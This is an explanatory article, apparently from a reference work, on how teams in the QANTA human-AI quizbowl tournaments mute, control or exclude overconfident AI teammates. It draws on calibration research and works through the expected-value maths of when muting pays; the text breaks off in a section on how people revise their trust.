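# Muting or excluding an unreliable AI teammate: how teams can control when an AI acts in shared decisions

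## Acting, advising and being excluded: the basic terms

People increasingly work in teams with AI systems that can act for the team as well as answer questions. Such a system may submit an answer, cast a vote or carry out a step of a task, and the team must accept the result. A team that finds its AI unreliable can exclude it altogether. It can also mute the AI, which means taking away its right to act for the team but still reading its answers as advice. There is little research on muting, and most of it is recent. The clearest test comes from a trivia competition that researchers ran in June 2025, once in person and once online, with human players and AI systems on the same teams.

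In one of those games, described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), an AI teammate interrupted the moderator about a dozen words into a question that mentioned a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The AI answered "Willy Wonka" with a stated confidence of 90%, but the right answer was Christ. Its human teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

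The game was quizbowl, which has two kinds of question. A *tossup* is a series of clues to a single answer, running from obscure to easy. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, gives the example of a tossup on King Lear that starts with a minor character and ends by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. Any player on either team may interrupt the reading, or *buzz*, and must answer immediately without consulting anyone. A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer before the question ends loses 5 points and locks out the player's whole team, so the opponents can wait for the remaining clues before answering. The team that wins the tossup gets a *bonus*, a three-part question worth 10 points per part, which its members may discuss. The Willy Wonka buzz therefore lost the team 5 points and any chance at the 10 points for the tossup and 30 for the bonus.

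### Who may act, and who sees what

An *action right* is permission for an AI to do something that binds the team without a person confirming it first. On a tossup, an AI with the action right can buzz, and the moderator then stops reading and takes the AI's guess as the team's response. *Advice* is AI output that people see and may use or ignore. To *mute* an AI is to remove its action right but let the team still see its advice. To *exclude* it is to remove both, or to leave it off the team in the first place.

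An *override* is narrower than any of these. A person sees one answer or action and stops or replaces it, and the AI keeps whatever rights it had. This is possible only if there is time between the AI's output and its effect. Tossups don't allow that time, so teams in the 2025 tournament had to decide beforehand whether an AI could buzz. They could mute an AI at the start of a game or after any tossup and its bonus, and the mute lasted until the game ended.

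In a halfway arrangement called *proxy action*, the AI supplies the answer and a person decides when it is submitted.

| Arrangement | Who submits the answer | What people see of the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Full action right | The AI, without confirmation | The answer as it takes effect, and any advice |
| Proxy action | A person picks the moment, the AI supplies the answer | Depends on the rules; possibly nothing until the answer is in |
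| Mute | People only | Advice |
| Exclude | People only | Nothing |

Gor and colleagues distinguish delegation from adoption. *Delegation* is deciding to let an AI act before seeing its output, as when a team leaves an AI unmuted on a tossup. *Adoption* is deciding whether to use its output after seeing it, as teams do on a bonus. One bonus part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. The human players guessed nitrogen. One AI teammate then offered carbon at 93% confidence, because it reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and another offered nitrogen at 87%. The team stayed with nitrogen and earned 10 points. It would have missed those points if the rules had required submitting the most confident AI answer.

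Someone deciding whether to delegate a question to an AI has only the AI's record and a guess about how hard the question will be, while someone deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer can look at the answer itself. Both decisions can go wrong through *over-reliance*, which is following an AI when it is wrong, or *under-reliance*, which is not following it when it is right.

What a mute leaves in place depends on who has access to which information, and that access runs both ways. On a tossup the AI received only the words that the moderator had read so far. After each word it produced a guess and a yes or no on whether to buzz. On a bonus it received the introductory line and the current part of the question. In the other direction, people saw nothing of the AI's thinking on a tossup until it buzzed. On a bonus they had to record their own guess first, and the screen then showed them each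 AI's guess, its confidence and a short explanation. (The researchers chose that order so that they could measure how far the AI changed people's minds.)

So a muted AI contributed nothing to a tossup, not even a hint to its teammates. It could still advise on bonuses, but only those its team had won the right to answer. The same term would describe a much milder measure in a setting where people could read the AI's running guesses.

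### Calibration and accuracy

*Calibration* is the match between an AI's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. The complaint against the Willy Wonka AI, that it had been sure, was about calibration. Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* makes the usual comparison with a weather forecast. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70% of them.

Accuracy is different from calibration. Suppose two AIs each guess the answers to 100 tossups and each gets 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence in every guess and the second reports 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, while the second is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

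Now suppose the team lets an AI buzz only at 90% confidence or more. The first AI never buzzes. The second buzzes every time and is wrong 30 times. Its 100 buzzes bring in 70 × 10 − 30 × 5 = 550 points, where a team that believed the 95% would have expected 95 × 10 − 5 × 5 = 925. Each of the 30 mistakes also locks the team out of a question that a human teammate might have answered a few clues later. (The first AI is no model player either, since a flat 70% gives no clue as to which 30 guesses are wrong. But the team's 90% rule does to it what the team meant the rule to do.)

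The second AI may be as good a source of answers as the first, since it gets just as many questions right. People who read its answer before using it can check it against what they know, and after a few rounds they may learn to treat its stated 95% confidence as 70%. Its advice hurts them only if they trust the stated confidence and give up a correct answer of their own. If the AI controls the buzzer, its teammates can't check the answer or discount the confidence before it acts.

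Researchers usually report calibration with one of two measures, and lower is better on both. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the first AI has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, and the second has an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.27. The Brier score reflects more than calibration, because it also falls when an AI is right more often or is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

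A system can also answer more or less often while its overall score hardly changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of factual recall without web access, in which a right answer scores plus one, a wrong answer minus one and an abstention zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Answering more often without any gain in knowledge would produce much the same result.

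### How well calibrated the models are

Quizbowl had produced evidence on this point before anyone let teams mute an AI. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) hired experienced writers and editors to produce 243 tossups that would be hard for language models and fair to people. The writers saw a model's guess and confidence after every sentence and revised the early clues until the model got them wrong. The researchers then ran 93 live matches with 17 human teams and three models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. People played against a model in 55 of the matches. The researchers set each model's buzz in advance, at the clue where its confidence would cross a fixed threshold, rather than having the models listen live.

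Match results alone don't separate knowledge from judgement about when to buzz, so the researchers also asked fifteen players to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, people were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When the guess was wrong, the models were typically more likely than people to buzz. The models' buzzing threshold may be partly to blame, because the researchers set it using ordinary quizbowl questions, which are easier. But a badly placed threshold can explain only one of the two failings, because moving it increases or decreases right and wrong buzzes together.

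Over most of a question, the best of the models guessed more accurately than the lower three quarters of the human players, but those players still had a better balance of right to wrong buzzes. Lack of knowledge therefore does not fully explain the models' weaker buzzing. One player remarked that the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at gauging how well they knew it. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence the models stated in words ranged from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for Mistral.

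Sung and colleagues also proposed a measure, CalScore, that accounts for timing. For each clue, it multiplies the model's confidence by +1 if the guess is right or −1 if it is wrong, and then by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the proportion of human buzzes up to that clue that were correct. A confident mistake therefore counts most when few people have worked out the answer, which is also when they are least able to catch it. The Willy Wonka buzz was this kind of mistake. Across the whole 2025 tournament, which used a different set of AI systems, 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of human buzzes.

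Newer models are better calibrated on the whole than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but their calibration varies widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with every answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

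| | Right answers | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The volunteer, one person with internet access and one minute per question, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the test but answered fewer questions correctly than either leading model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a sharper example of good calibration despite lower accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.13, about the same as the 0.12 of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1.

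In September 2026, Sánchez tested six newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or higher. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. When it had only the relevant documents, its answers in the same band averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, its average confidence was 93.5% and 88.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 did less well at lower confidence levels. With only the relevant documents, 65% of the answers it gave a confidence in the eighties were right, though there were just 20 of them. The test is small. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader sometimes rejected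 correct answers in unexpected wording, so the real gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably somewhat narrower.

Difficulty seems to matter as much as the choice of model. The two leaders on ConfidenceBench had much larger calibration errors in February 2026 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of extremely hard expert questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.9% right with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46%. Scale AI calculates these errors with a root-mean-square formula, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, but that alone could hardly account for a rise from 9% to 50%. A team that has found its AI trustworthy on easy questions therefore still knows little about whether to let it use the buzzer on hard ones.

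### The four stages of automation

Engineers were dividing up a machine's role long before language models. An influential early scale ranked automation along a single line of ten levels, on which a machine with less autonomy does less. Such a scale has no natural place for a machine that works out answers but is not allowed to submit them.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function separately, at any level from fully manual to fully automatic. In a tossup, the AI performs all four. It takes in the clues as they come, works out which answers fit them, chooses an answer and when to buzz, and buzzes. Muting the AI blocks the last step but leaves its analysis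 available as advice later, while excluding it removes all four functions.

Proxy action fits the scheme less neatly because it splits the third function. Choosing in quizbowl involves two judgements, what to answer and when to commit to it, and Parasuraman and colleagues group both under that function. The models in GRACE were much better at judging what to answer than when to commit. A team with an AI like that has reason to take over the timing and keep using the AI's answers.

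## The settings a team can choose from

In the 2025 tournament, teams could restrain an AI on tossups only by muting it. Each team had two AIs and could mute either for the rest of a game, while still seeing its suggestions on bonuses. Gor and colleagues meant the mute as a counterpart to the shouts and glares that a human teammate gets for buzzing badly, but it lasted longer than those reactions do. A team that muted an AI after the third of a game's 20 tossups gave up its buzzes on the other 17, including any that would have been correct.

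The tournament was part of a competition series called QANTA, short for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity". The organisers wrote a longer set of controls for the next event, in June 2026. QANTA's *Human Rules* for that year let a team pick one of three modes before the game. Under *full autonomy*, the default, a computer buzzes and answers on its own. In the *fully controlled* mode, which is proxy action, people buzz on a computer's behalf, and the moderator scores the computer's answer like any other. The third mode, the mute, prevents the computer from buzzing at all.

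All three modes apply only to tossups. The rules don't stop a muted computer from advising on bonuses, so presumably it still does. But a 2026 team that looks at its computers' answers earns 5 points for a correct bonus part instead of 10.

### Changing the setting during a game

A team may change its mode once, at halftime. Once per game, between tossups, the captain may also tell the moderator to mute a computer. A mute that the team chooses at halftime doesn't count towards this limit. A team can give a muted computer the buzzer back only at halftime, either with full autonomy or with a person controlling it.

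Suppose a 2026 game also has 20 tossups, with halftime after the tenth. If the captain mutes an AI after the third tossup, it misses seven questions, and the team can decide at halftime whether to unmute it. If the captain mutes it after the twelfth, it misses the last eight and can't return, just as in 2025. The new rules therefore reduce the downside of early mutes, which a team is most likely to want to reverse because it has the least evidence when it makes them.

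In exchange, mid-game mutes are more limited. Gor and colleagues mention no limit on mutes in 2025. In 2026, a captain who uses the mute on one AI may have to keep the other until halftime, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to the whole team or to each computer. Giving the captain this decision is also new. QANTA otherwise follows the conventions of ACF, a quizbowl organisation whose rules don't require captains to have a special role.

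The captain can also mute the computer partially, because the rules let the captain bar it from interrupting, from answering, or from both. The rules don't define these terms, but a bar on interrupting alone presumably means that the computer must wait until the moderator has finished the question before it may answer. That would have prevented the Willy Wonka buzz, and the computer could still have tried a tossup that nobody else knew after hearing all the clues.

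A setting that bars the computer only from answering is harder to make sense of. Presumably the computer could still buzz to stop the reading, and a person would then have to supply the answer, the reverse of proxy action. This could help a player who knew the answer but hesitated to buzz. Other players would risk losing 5 points, because the buzz gives no hint of the computer's answer.

### What people and computers know during a tossup

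In 2025, people saw nothing of an AI's output on a tossup until it buzzed. In 2026, QANTA lets them see a computer's confidence while the moderator reads, to help them buzz on its behalf. The rules mention only the confidence, not the guess, so the person at the buzzer may see a confidence of 90% without seeing the answer it refers to. Similarly, human teammates may gesture to show each other how confident they are, but they may not convey an answer.

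Some computers may not supply a confidence figure. QANTA's *Computer Rules* make it optional, but its guide for builders, *Computer Teams*, lists it among the outputs every system should produce.

Human players hear the other team's wrong answers, while computers are told only that an answer was wrong. A computer may therefore repeat the opponents' mistake. Its team loses no points, because the penalty applies only to the first wrong buzz, but it loses its chance at the tossup and the bonus.

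A computer may also buzz too soon after an opponent's error. QANTA's *Rules Overview* gives each team one buzz per tossup, so once the opponents have answered wrongly, the remaining team can safely wait for the last and easiest clue, as a person normally would. *Computer Teams* lists the text and images revealed so far as the inputs for a tossup, but not an opponent's mistake, so an autonomous computer may well buzz at its usual level of confidence. In the fully controlled mode, a person can hold the buzz until the end.

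The 2026 questions include pictures. People see each picture while the moderator reads the words that go with it, but computers receive it only after the moderator has finished those words, a delay meant to allow for human reaction time. Someone controlling a computer may therefore see a picture before the computer's displayed confidence takes it into account.

### Comparing the options

Nobody has measured how much attention each option takes, so the last column of this table is an inference from what the rules require people to do.

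| Option | Who starts the AI's action | Who can stop it | What people see | Can the team undo it? | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy (both years) | The AI | Nobody, once it buzzes | 2025: nothing until the buzz. 2026: possibly its confidence | Yes, by muting it between tossups | Low: keep track of its mistakes |
| Fully controlled (2026) | A person | The same person, by not buzzing | Its confidence, then its answer after the buzz | At halftime | High: watch the confidence while following the clues |
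| Mute (2025) | Nobody | Not needed | Its bonus answers | Not until the next game | One decision, then none |
| Mute (2026) | Nobody | Not needed | Its bonus answers, if the team chooses to look | At halftime | One decision, plus a review at halftime |
| Bar on interrupting only (2026) | The AI, probably once the reading ends | Nobody, once it buzzes | As under full autonomy | At halftime | Low |
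| Leaving the AI out of the draft (both years) | Nobody on this team | Not needed | Its buzzes for other teams | At the next draft | None in play, but the team must follow its record |

Full autonomy protects a team from missing an answer that only the AI knows, and it makes full use of the AI's speed. However, the team cannot stop a confident early mistake, because the moderator has accepted the answer by the time anyone hears it. The team also cannot make the AI more cautious, because the builder controls that, typically by setting a confidence threshold above which the system buzzes. Gor and colleagues describe a stricter 2025 system that consulted two language models and reported zero confidence unless they gave exactly the same answer.

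Raising the confidence threshold can make a system's buzzes much more accurate, but also later. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, describe a system they entered in the 2026 challenge. They tried three thresholds on a small set of practice tossups. With a threshold of 75%, only 25% of the system's buzzes were right. At 85% the figure was 75%, and at 90% every buzz was right, though the system buzzed much later. All three results are multiples of 25%, so the set may have contained only a handful of questions. They chose 90%, and in the official evaluation 72.5% of the buzzes were right. Human teammates who found this accuracy too low could mute the system or control its buzzer, but they couldn't raise its threshold to 95%.

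The fully controlled mode prevents buzzes that a person considers premature. It doesn't prevent wrong answers, since the person may not see the guess and has to judge it by a confidence figure that may be inflated. Someone who trusted a "90%" from Das and Provath's system would have expected far fewer mistakes than it made. Unlike a fixed threshold, a person can learn to discount the figure. But the mode can also lose the team a tossup, because an opponent can buzz while the person is deciding, or while they have stopped watching the computer to work out the answer themselves.

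Muting the AI prevents all its buzzes, right and wrong, but its bad advice on bonuses can still mislead the team. Barring it from interrupting keeps some of its right answers but gives up its speed, which helps most on obscure early clues. The AI can still be wrong at the end of a question, though in 2025 such a mistake would have lost the team no points.

### Leaving an AI out of the draft

A team can avoid both the buzzes and the advice of a particular AI by not choosing it. In both years the teams drafted their AI teammates, with the weakest team choosing first. In 2025 they knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", and at first had no information about how good they were. The organisers' sign-up page, *2025 human teams*, advised players not to choose computers that "neg", quizbowl slang for interrupting with a wrong answer and losing points. Teams couldn't use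 this advice in the first round, but afterwards they could judge the AIs by the buzzes they had heard.

If one team avoids an unreliable AI in a draft, another team may end up with it. In the 2025 in-person event, each team picked two AIs in a "snake" order, from the weakest team up to the strongest and back down. With four teams and eight AIs, the weakest team would get the first choice and the last AI left. The 2026 rules let the weakest team take both of its AIs at once, so the leftovers would go to the strongest team, which would then need the mute most.

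The online event in 2025 didn't have enough AIs for every team, so the two teams in each game drafted from the whole pool, and neither could use an AI that its opponent had picked. The playoffs at both events worked the same way, which gave the remaining teams a better chance of getting the AIs they wanted.

Gor and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to turn the teams' choices into a rating for each AI, then compared the ratings with how the AIs performed. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rank orders. A value of 1 means the orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

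| Event | Points on tossups | Points on bonuses | All points | Accuracy of buzzes | Accuracy of first buzzes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.81* | 0.74* | 0.76* | 0.79* | 0.67 |
| Online | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.71* |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Teams clearly preferred better AIs at the in-person event. Online, the correlations were all positive, but only one was significant. Gor and colleagues point out that players in the same room talked more about what the AIs were like, which may explain the gap, though it could also be chance, since each event had only eight AIs. At both events the ratings correlated more closely with tossup points than with bonus points, possibly because everyone in a game hears an AI's buzzes, while only its own team sees its bonus advice. If so, drafting is better at screening out AIs that buzz recklessly than AIs that give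 bad advice.

The 2026 rules require at least one computer per team, but a team could come close to playing without AIs by muting its computers on tossups and declining to look at their answers on bonuses. This wasn't possible in 2025, when the screen showed the AIs' answers on every bonus part. QANTA offers special recognition to the system that human teams choose most often, which gives builders a reason to care about being left out.

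### Defaults and friction

The setting a team ends up with depends partly on how much effort it takes to change settings. Gor and colleagues warn that their interface may have inflated muting in 2025 because it required an explicit action before each tossup. They suggest a "default-on with quick toggle" design instead. Requiring an action before each tossup is hard to reconcile with a mute that lasted for the rest of the game, which should have needed only one action. Perhaps teams or moderators had to confirm each AI's status before every question.

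If so, the interface would have reminded teams of the mute option up to 20 times a game, which could well have made muting more common. Requiring effort to mute would have made it less common. Because the mute was permanent, a high share of muted questions can result from very few decisions. A team that muted an AI after the fourth tossup made a single decision, but the AI was silent for 16 questions.

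Gor and colleagues reply that teams muted more on some topics than on others and learned as they went, which suggests the muting was strategic rather than random. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how often teams would have muted with a different interface, because friction could raise muting on every topic and leave the differences between topics intact.

The 2026 rules changed several of these things at once. Full autonomy is the stated default, so AIs are free to buzz unless their team changes the setting. The limit of one mid-game mute should make captains slower to use it. But teams can restore an AI at halftime, which makes an early mute less drastic and could encourage more early muting. Even with full records from both years, it would be hard to separate these effects, because the questions, the AIs and the bonus scoring also changed.

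QANTA scheduled the 2026 tournament for June 27 in person and June 28 online. The organisers published the previous year's winners and detailed statistics in QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, but there is no published equivalent for the human teams of 2026, and no outcomes have been reported for the three modes. The 2026 QANTA leaderboard ranks the AI systems and has no data on modes or mutes. Das and Provath's system scored 33.8% in its "adoption" column, which they describe as the rate at which human participants accepted the system's answers. According to the leaderboard's manual, however, another language model, gpt-4o-mini, accepted or rejected those answers.

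## When muting pays, and when to do it

A team should mute an AI if it expects to score more without the AI's buzzes than with them. With 10 points for a right answer and a penalty of 5 for a wrong one, a buzz that has a chance *p* of being right is worth on average

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 points.

An AI that is right half the time scores an average of 2.5 points per buzz, but its average falls to zero if it is right only a third of the time.

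A positive value isn't enough to justify leaving the AI active, because the team might have scored on the same question without it. The *fallback value*, *V*, is the number of points the team can expect from a question if the AI stays silent. The AI should keep the buzzer only if 15*p* − 5 is greater than *V*, which means that

*p* > (5 + *V*)/15.

If nobody else on the team would score, *V* is 0 and the AI needs to be right more than a third of the time. QANTA's 2026 rules give the same figure as a rough break-even for anyone thinking of buzzing. If *V* is 4, the AI needs to be right more than 60% of the time.

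An ordinary player provides a fallback of about 4 points. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, collected 3.9 million records of people playing on a practice website and found that the average player was right about 60% of the time. Someone with that record who always got to buzz would average 15 × 0.6 − 5 = 4 points, so replacing that player with an AI would help only if the AI were right more than 60% of the time. In general, if a person is certain to get the buzz, the AI has to be more accurate than that person. In a real game nobody is certain to get the buzz, because an opponent may be faster or the question may be too hard. That lowers *V*, so letting the AI buzz can be worthwhile even when its teammates are more accurate.

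Muting the AI changes nothing on questions that a person would have answered first anyway. Gor and colleagues report that in 2025, people answered 17.9% of tossups before any AI buzzed. *p* and *V* should therefore describe only the questions on which the AI would buzz first. *V* also includes whatever the team's other AI would score, so a team has more reason to mute a mediocre AI if its other AI is good than if both are mediocre.

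The formula also applies outside quizbowl. If a right action gains *G* points and a wrong one loses *L*, the AI needs *p* > (*L* + *V*)/(*G* + *L*). If a mistake loses nine times what a success gains, the AI must be right more than 90% of the time, even when the team has no competent human alternative (*V* = 0).

### Trying it on the 2025 averages

Across the 2025 tournament 70.6% of AI buzzes were right, which makes the average AI buzz worth 5.6 points. Human buzzes were right 80% of the time and so were worth 7 points. (Both values are a little low if some of the wrong buzzes came at the end of a question, where they cost nothing.)

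The humans' 7 points exceed the AI's 5.6, but the team earns them only when a human gets to buzz. If the humans would get the buzz on a share *q* of the questions that the AI would otherwise take, and the team scores nothing on the rest, the fallback value is 7*q*. Muting helps if 7*q* is more than 5.6, so the humans would need to get the buzz on more than about 80% of those questions. Few teams could count on that against good opponents.

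This calculation leaves out the lockout and the bonus. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the lockout can give the opponents 10 points on top of the 5 that the team loses. Teams in 2025 got 81.7% of bonus parts right after seeing their AIs' suggestions, or about 24.5 points per bonus, so winning a tossup was worth about 34.5 points in total. A muted AI still advises on bonuses, so the 24.5 points apply whether or not it is muted.

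The table shows how often the humans would have to get the buzz for muting an average AI to help the team. The figures are based on the assumptions that a team has an 80% chance of answering correctly after its opponents' mistake and that opposing players are right on 80% of their buzzes. The margin is the team's points minus the opponents'.

| What the team counts | If nobody buzzes when its humans don't | If the opponents buzz when its humans don't |
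|---|---|---|
| Its own points, tossups only | 80% | 74% |
| Its own points, with bonuses | 86% | 82% |
| The margin, tossups only | 60% | 80% |
| The margin, with bonuses | 70% | 85% |

Adding the bonus makes muting harder to justify, because the points for a right answer more than triple while the penalty stays at 5. Counting the opponents' points makes muting easier to justify if the question would otherwise go unanswered, because the opponents can then score only after a wrong buzz. If the opponents were about to buzz anyway, the AI's speed takes points away from them, and the required share rises back to 80% or more. The 80% chance after a lockout is a guess. Rodriguez and colleagues assume 100% in their simulations because skilled players nearly always know the answer by the end, but the 2025 questions were unusually hard. With 100%, the last row becomes 65% and 82%.

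Under all these assumptions, a team should mute an average AI only if its human players are fairly dominant. But the AIs that teams were inclined to mute were probably not average. The 70.6% covers only buzzes that AIs made while unmuted, so if teams tended to mute the worse AIs, those AIs would have been right less often than that. In the simplest version of the calculation, a team should mute an AI that is right on half its buzzes once the humans would get the buzz 36% of the time, rather than 80%.

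The human average has a similar problem. People were right on 80% of the questions they chose to buzz on. Muting an AI would leave them to answer other questions, including some they know less about, so they could well be less accurate on those.

After an opponent's mistake, the second team faces no penalty for a wrong answer, so an AI's buzz is worth 10*p* and the AI should buzz only if *p* > *V*/10. Removing the penalty lowers the threshold for a given *V*, but *V* is also at its highest because the humans can safely wait for the final clue. If they would be right 80% of the time at that point, the AI should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

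### A mute is a threshold that the AI can't reach

QANTA's submission site for the 2025 competition let builders set their AI's confidence threshold from 0 to 1. An AI would buzz immediately at 0 and wait until it was certain at 1. Muting an AI has the same effect on its buzzes as setting the threshold above 1, because its confidence can never get that high.

Muting is the most extreme of many possible settings, and it may be too extreme for an AI that knows a lot but overstates its confidence. Suppose an AI buzzes 20 times. It gets eight of ten right at about 95% confidence, but only four of ten at about 80% confidence. The fallback value is 5 points per question.

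| Setting | Points from the AI's buzzes | Points from the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI active | 12 × 10 − 8 × 5 = 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Mute it | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 100 |
| Raise its threshold to 90% | 8 × 10 − 2 × 5 = 70 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 120 |

Muting this AI is better than leaving it alone, but raising the threshold is better still. In practice the gain from raising it could be larger or smaller, because the AI may still buzz later on questions where it first holds back, when it has heard more clues but an opponent has had more time.

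The right threshold is the stated confidence at which the AI's real accuracy reaches (5 + *V*)/15. With *V* at 4, that is 60% for a well-calibrated AI, but 85% for one that always overstates its chances by 25 percentage points. Recalibrating the AI so that it reports 60% when it used to report 85% produces the same buzzes as raising the threshold from 60% to 85%. Recalibration is more useful when the fallback value *V* varies between questions, because the team can then compare the recalibrated confidence with each question's threshold.

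A team can't work out where to put the threshold from a single calibration score, and some scores are misleading. QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* measures calibration on bonuses as the average gap between an AI's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% has an average gap of 0.42. If it always reported 100%, the gap would fall to 0.30. So any AI that is right more than half the time can score better on this measure by being overconfident. A team would learn more from counting how often the AI was right when it reported 70%, 80% and 90% confidence.

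A higher threshold works only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. Rodriguez and colleagues found a case where confidence was too weak a signal of correctness. They paired one question-answering model, whose answers stayed the same, with several methods for deciding when to buzz. The systems were small neural networks that predate today's language models.

| When the system buzzes | Quizbowl score |
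|---|---|
| When raw confidence passes a tuned threshold | −9.98 |
| When a trained network recommends it | −2.31 |
| When a trained network that also tracks earlier guesses recommends it | −1.01 |
| As soon as the model settles on the right answer | 2.19 |

With the raw threshold, the system answered far too readily, especially early in the question, even though the researchers had tuned the threshold on separate data. The trained networks did better by using the ten leading guesses, the gaps between their scores and how those scores changed as the moderator read on. If the top answer keeps changing, a high score for the latest one means little. The last row is an ideal that requires knowing the answer. It shows that the model's guesses were good enough to earn a positive score, although anyone watching it play with the raw threshold would have wanted to mute it.

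AIs make some mistakes with such high confidence that almost any threshold would let them through. QANTA's account of the 2025 results describes a question about Clara Schumann on which people often waited while AIs guessed Liszt or Chopin with high confidence. If most of an AI's errors are like this, the team can't reliably use its confidence to tell them from its correct answers, and muting may be the best remedy. It may also be the only one available. Teams in 2025 couldn't change the threshold, so they had to choose between the first two rows of the 20-buzz example.

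### Learning from a few buzzes

A team has to estimate *p* from little evidence, since an AI may buzz only a few times in a game. A standard way to describe such an estimate is a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* work like counts of right and wrong buzzes. Each right buzz adds 1 to *a*, each wrong buzz adds 1 to *b*, and the estimated accuracy is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A team that starts from Beta(7, 3) expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, close to the tournament average, and holds that view about as firmly as if it had heard ten buzzes. One wrong buzz lowers the estimate to 7/11, or 64%. A second lowers it to 7/12, or 58%. If the fallback value is 4 points, the AI needs to be right 60% of the time, so the second mistake puts the estimate below the threshold.

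How quickly this happens depends on the starting belief. A team that has heard the AI buzz in several games might start from Beta(14, 6), which also has a mean of 70%. Its estimate would then fall below 60% only after four wrong buzzes in a row. In the first round of 2025, teams had no such experience, so they had good reason to change their minds faster.

An estimated accuracy below 60% is also weak evidence that the AI's true accuracy is below 60%. Under Beta(7, 3), the chance that the true accuracy is below 60% is 23%, and two wrong buzzes raise that chance only to 53%. The expected loss from leaving the AI active is small. At an estimated accuracy of 58%, its next buzz is worth 3.75 points, a quarter of a point less than the fallback.

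Whether the team should mute the AI now depends on whether it can unmute it later. Suppose the mute is permanent, as it was within each 2025 game, and the AI would buzz ten more times. Muting now saves an average of a quarter of a point on the next question. But there is a 58% chance that the next buzz would be right, which would raise the AI's estimated accuracy to 62% and make it worth keeping. A permanent mute gives up that possibility. If the team waits and mutes only when further mistakes make it worthwhile, it can expect to finish the ten questions about 2 points better off than if it mutes now.

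Waiting remains the better choice as long as the AI has at least three buzzes left. With only one or two left, the team has too little time to use what it learns and should mute the AI as soon as the estimate falls below 60%. After a third mistake in a row, the team should mute the AI even with ten buzzes left, because the estimate would be 54%, each further buzz would lose the team nearly a point on average, and the AI would need two right answers to get back to 60%. So the team should mute the AI permanently one mistake after the simple break-even point, except near the end of the game.

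A team can mute an AI sooner when the mute is reversible, because muting it wrongly does less harm. If the team can restore the AI at any time and can still find out how it would have done, muting loses no information, and the team should mute the AI at its second mistake. A team can undo the 2026 mute only at halftime, so it should wait longer than that, but not as long as it would for a permanent mute.

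Giving the AI another chance also risks more when its mistakes do more damage. The quarter-point loss from one more buzz is based on a penalty of only 5 points. If a wrong action could wipe out a month's work, the team would want to learn about the AI without letting it act again.

An oracle policy picks the best muting choices afterwards, using full knowledge of the questions and answers. It can mute an AI just before its first damaging mistake because it doesn't have to learn from experience that the AI is unreliable. A team that used its evidence perfectly would often mute later, so a gap between a team and the oracle doesn't by itself mean that the team reasoned badly.

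### How people revise their estimates

People don't usually update their beliefs as fast as the Beta calculation does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and 7,200 decisions. Each participant worked through ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and pictures, in varying order, with a simulated AI assistant. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, but didn't tell the participants.

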